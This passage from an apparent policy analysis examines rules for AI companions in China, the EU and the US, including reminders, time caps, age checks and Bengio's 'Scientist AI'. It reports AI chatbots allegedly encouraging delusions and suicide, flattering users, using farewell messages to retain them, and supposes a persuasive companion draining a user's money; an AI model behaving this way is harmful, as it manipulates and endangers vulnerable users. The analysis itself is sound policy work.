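The two-hour reminder applies to everyone under the full text, which is available in Japanese translation as シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Latham & Watkins present the reminder as a response to signs of dependence. The exit rule would forbid much of what Chen and Hiniker's interviewees described, such as the farewell conversation that made a woman doubt her decision to delete her app.

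It is unclear, for example, whether a talking bear that calls itself a child's best friend offers a virtual intimate relationship, since it is neither a partner nor a relative. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, object that the measures define key terms loosely and use too simple a standard to identify vulnerable people. They would also consider a user's mental condition, which would protect some adults whom an age limit misses. But providers would then have to find out who is depressed or confused, which means collecting very sensitive information.

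CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* describes an earlier draft that also barred services from imitating an elderly user's relatives. The final text requires only guidance, risk warnings and help for elderly users. Unless another rule prevents it, a care robot could therefore speak to a man with dementia in the voice of his late wife. He might find this comforting, but he probably wouldn't remember a warning that the voice isn't really hers.

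The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, even when a violation endangers life and causes harm. Regulators can also suspend a service, which is a much greater threat to a large company.

### The EU's oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but most AI companions fall outside this requirement. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard its output and stop it. These abilities are close to the combination of knowledge and power that Sterz and colleagues require.

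The Act counts a system as high-risk if its use is on a list that includes hiring, education and policing, or if it forms part of certain regulated products. Companionship isn't on the list. A companion that infers sadness from a user's voice might qualify, because the list includes emotion recognition from biometric data. But *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025), an opinion piece from Cambridge's Bennett School, points out that the rules on emotion recognition don't cover the conversational patterns that companions try to read. Those rules therefore wouldn't cover a chatbot that infers the same sadness from typed messages. Some AI therapy products could qualify as medical devices, which are among the regulated products.

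The EU AI Act requires an organisation such as a hospital to assign competent people to oversee any high-risk system it uses, but this duty doesn't apply to someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Even if an AI companion were classed as high-risk, a widower using it at home wouldn't have to appoint an overseer. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act.

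Other parts of the Act do apply to AI companions. Providers must tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The Bennett School piece criticises the prohibitions for concentrating on workplaces and schools. That is true of the ban on emotion recognition, but the ban on manipulation isn't limited to those settings. Breaches would be hard to prove, though, because a regulator would have to show that a technique impaired someone's ability to decide, and gradual influence over a year leaves no single decision to examine.

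### Limits that companies set, and the lawsuits against OpenAI

Companies sometimes set limits before a law requires them. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November, and limited them to two hours a day in the meantime. This was stricter than SB 243, which allows minors to talk to companion chatbots for any length of time if the required reminders appear. But a company can drop a voluntary limit whenever it wants, and Character.AI is about to have a new owner.

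Lawsuits can make a company keep its promises. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

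Legal claims about how a company presented its product are useful for oversight because a court can judge them without understanding how the model works. It can compare what OpenAI told customers with what the company's own tests and records showed. However, a company could respond by promising less without changing the product.

US law still barely addresses adults' dependence on AI companions. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and* (2026) finds no US statute like China's general rule against inducing dependence. Laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect in January 2027 restrict some manipulative tactics, such as messages that simulate abandonment, but only for minors.

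### Whether reminders and time limits work

Most users already know that their companion is AI, so a reminder gives them no new information. The Bennett School piece quotes a Reddit user in a relationship with an AI companion: "I don't doubt the reality of my relationship with her". Disclosure is still worth requiring because it prevents outright deception, but it seems to do little about attachment. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, it also didn't reduce the influence of a reply.

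The content of a warning probably matters. In the simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, wardens that explained their concern gave much better protection than those that could send only a fixed notice. A pop-up about the time is more like the fixed notice.

Reminders also come late. People grew closer to a chatbot in the study by Akbulut and colleagues, and sadder about parting from one in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The daily sessions in both lasted at most 20 minutes, so neither California's three-hour reminder nor China's two-hour one would have appeared.

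Allan Brooks, the opposite case, spent 300 hours with ChatGPT, or roughly 14 hours a day. If he had spent them in long unbroken sessions, the Chinese rule would have produced up to 150 reminders, while California's would have produced none because he is an adult. It is hard to say whether the reminders would have helped a man who thought the fate of the world depended on him. They might at least have prompted him to sleep, and a count of them could have alerted the provider.

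A time cap ends the session, so it is stronger than a reminder. It should work best when the harm comes from long use, as when someone talks until four in the morning. A cap of one hour a day would have stopped most of Brooks's conversation. But it would have allowed every session in the two trials, so a cap that people would tolerate can't be expected to prevent attachment.

### Whether age checks work

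Age checks should be easiest in China, where apps can check a phone number or national identity number at registration, but Just Security reports that minors get round this by registering with an adult's number. When ByteDance closed the custom characters on Doubao, its main AI app, it directed users to Maoxiang, a companion app it also owns. Maoxiang's minor mode leaves only four characters, including a physics teacher and a classical Chinese tutor. But the app's privacy policy said only that the platform "may" require age verification, and a child who didn't mention their age could end up in the ordinary version.

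In the US, Linthicum and colleagues prefer age checks on the device to age checks in each app, but acknowledge that no trusted third party can yet provide device checks at scale. California's age signal is a step towards this, and it spares children from giving identity documents to every chatbot company. But if a child borrows a parent's phone, the phone may still report the parent's age.

A provider can estimate age from how someone writes. If it treats users of uncertain age as children, some adults will lose access or have to prove their age, but treating them as adults will let more children through. It makes sense to accept misclassifying many adults as children when enforcing a ban on sexual role play with children. The argument is weaker for a crisis feature that adults also need.

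Age is a rough guide to vulnerability. It distinguishes a 12-year-old from most adults, but not a recently bereaved man of 60 from a neighbour of the same age.

### Moving a companion and losing one

Users can respond to a limit on their AI companion by moving it to another platform. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, analysed 41,867 Reddit posts and comments, surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13 who had companions, mostly on general chatbots. People tried to preserve a companion's character after an update by writing instructions for its behaviour or recreating it on another company's AI. These users found changes by the platform more disruptive than the opinions of friends, online communities or the public.

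This limits what any single provider can achieve. If a careful company makes its chatbot more distant, its most attached users may rebuild the old character on a less careful service, which would reduce the number of people at risk at the first company but not overall. The sample came largely from communities devoted to AI relationships, so it can't show how many people would move.

A national rule reaches more services, but China's experience suggests it reaches the largest ones first. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen had about 166 million. The companies behind both apps said they would shut down user-built characters around 15 July, only ten days after giving notice. Just Security reports that smaller apps kept running, so users could move to companies that regulators were watching less closely.

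The closures also hurt people. Some users mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives or partners. Others had talked to a companion every day for two years and come to regard it as a lover, and were angry that it would disappear in ten days. Some parents were relieved. The protests over GPT-4o had already shown that withdrawing a model can distress the people the withdrawal is meant to protect, but here a rule against dependence suddenly took companions away from people who already relied on them.

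The Chinese measures require providers to give notice before they close a service, but set no minimum length for it. Longer notice would give people time to save their conversations and prepare for the loss. A provider could also immediately stop new users from creating a kind of character, but phase out existing ones over several months. This would do less for people already attached, but it would avoid most of the grief.

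### Systems that only answer questions

Some researchers would limit what kinds of AI systems are built, as well as how people may use them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes "Scientist AI" as an alternative to AI agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. One part of Scientist AI would propose theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving its answers as probabilities. Its designers would train it to explain the world rather than to please people or act on its own plans.

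Building AI systems that have no goals and never learn from approval would remove one cause of trouble in intimate settings. Such a system would have no reason to flatter a lonely man or try to keep him at home. But it would probably disappoint him as a companion. If he asked whether it had missed him, it should say that it can't miss anyone, and he might prefer an app that claims it did.

But a system that only answers questions can still have great influence. The AI advisers studied by Jones and colleagues did nothing but discuss questions, and people often followed advisers that were wrong. An honest system can also affect the outcome it predicts. Suppose a woman asks how likely her marriage is to end within five years. If the answer is below 50%, she will make an effort, and the chance will be 20%. If the answer is 50% or more, she will give up on her husband, and the chance will be 80%.

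| What the system tells her | What she does | Actual chance that the marriage ends |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Makes an effort | 20% |
| 80% | Gives up | 80% |

Two different forecasts of a woman's chance of divorce can each be accurate once she has heard them. A system trained only for accuracy has no reason to prefer one over the other, although the choice may decide whether she stays married. Its designers could instead ask it to predict what would happen if she never heard the forecast. Suppose it then gives a 40% chance of divorce, and hearing this leads her to work on the marriage, which lowers the chance to 20%. The forecast was honest, but it is wrong for her.

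A company could also build an agent out of a system that has no goals. It could have the system estimate how long the user would keep talking after each reply a companion might send, then send the reply with the highest estimate. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly made models more persuasive by choosing among candidate replies. The limit on the system would therefore need a matching limit on the questions a company may ask it.

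Bengio and colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates whether another system's action would cause harm and blocks it if the probability is too high. In an AI companion, the guardrail could catch a reply that encourages suicide. For subtler harm, someone would first have to specify what counts as harm, which is as difficult here as it was for verification.

### What users and therapists say in favour of companions

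Limits can also take away something valuable. Asked about restrictions like China's, a therapist told TechRadar that "being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful", a quote the article uses as its headline. About half of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed mentioned past trauma when explaining why their AI relationships worked for them. Eight volunteered that they were neurodivergent, and many of the eight called this a key reason. Five had human partners, so an AI companion doesn't always replace a human one.

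The shortage of human help makes the objection stronger. The Bennett School piece reports that in England's health service, 16,522 people had waited more than 18 months for mental health treatment, compared with 2,059 for planned physical care. The UK Council for Psychotherapy has argued that governments should invest in public AI companions to relieve the pressure. A public service would at least have no subscription to sell, but it might be judged on how many people it keeps off the waiting list.

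In a study that Just Security cites, 91.7% of young people in the US who asked chatbots for mental health advice found it helpful. But in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people also rated flattering answers as better. Reports of benefit are good evidence that people value something, but weaker evidence that it helps them.

Professionals disagree about who should provide therapy. Kyle Hillman of the social workers' association in Illinois called the state's act, which reserves therapy for licensed people, "a win for both public protection and professional integrity", as Southern Illinois Now reported. Social workers stand to gain from such a law, but they also see clients whom bad advice has harmed. One compromise, which Illinois appears to rule out, would let a licensed therapist prescribe a chatbot for a fixed number of weeks and review the conversations.

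Broad restrictions on minors raise a similar problem. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. He feared that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban", according to Newsday (2025). TechNet, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, told Tech Policy Press that the bill also threatened access to learning tools and crisis help. These companies have obvious commercial reasons to object, but the worry about a ban is still reasonable, since no company can guarantee what a language model will never say. SB 1119, which OpenAI supported, instead sets a standard of reasonable measures.

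Participants in the workshop that Linthicum and colleagues describe couldn't agree on where protecting adults becomes paternalism. Some limits avoid most of this dispute. An AI companion can be required to let users leave and barred from emptying their bank accounts without depriving anyone of a relationship they value. A ban on romantic companions for adults would need much stronger evidence than trials and interviews have produced so far.

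### Whether today's bounds will hold for stronger systems

A time limit protects users less as a companion becomes more persuasive. If a new version has twice the influence per minute, half an hour with it affects the user as much as an hour did before. To keep the same protection, a regulator would still have to evaluate the companion's influence and shorten the limit.

Limits on authority hold better if something other than the companion enforces them. A bank can refuse a payment above £50 no matter who or what requests it. But this restricts only what the companion can do directly. Romance fraudsters don't need access to their victims' accounts, because they persuade the victims to pay. A very persuasive companion could do the same, so she could lose more than the ceiling of £600 a year. A bank could add a waiting period for unusually large transfers, which would also protect her against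 fraudsters.

The choice of whom to protect may also go out of date. Laws single out children because they are easier to influence than most adults. If AI systems became good enough at influencing people, ordinary adults might be about as easy to influence as children are now, and an age limit of 18 would leave them unprotected.

California and China both require a new assessment when an AI companion changes substantially, but a series of small updates could avoid triggering one. Suppose each monthly update makes a companion 2% better at keeping people talking. Each update might be too small to count as a substantial modification, yet after two years the companion would be about 61% better at it (1.02²⁴ ≈ 1.61). A regulator could compare each new version with the last assessed version instead of last month's. Or permission to offer a companion could expire after a year, and the provider would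 have to show that the old limits still worked before renewing it.
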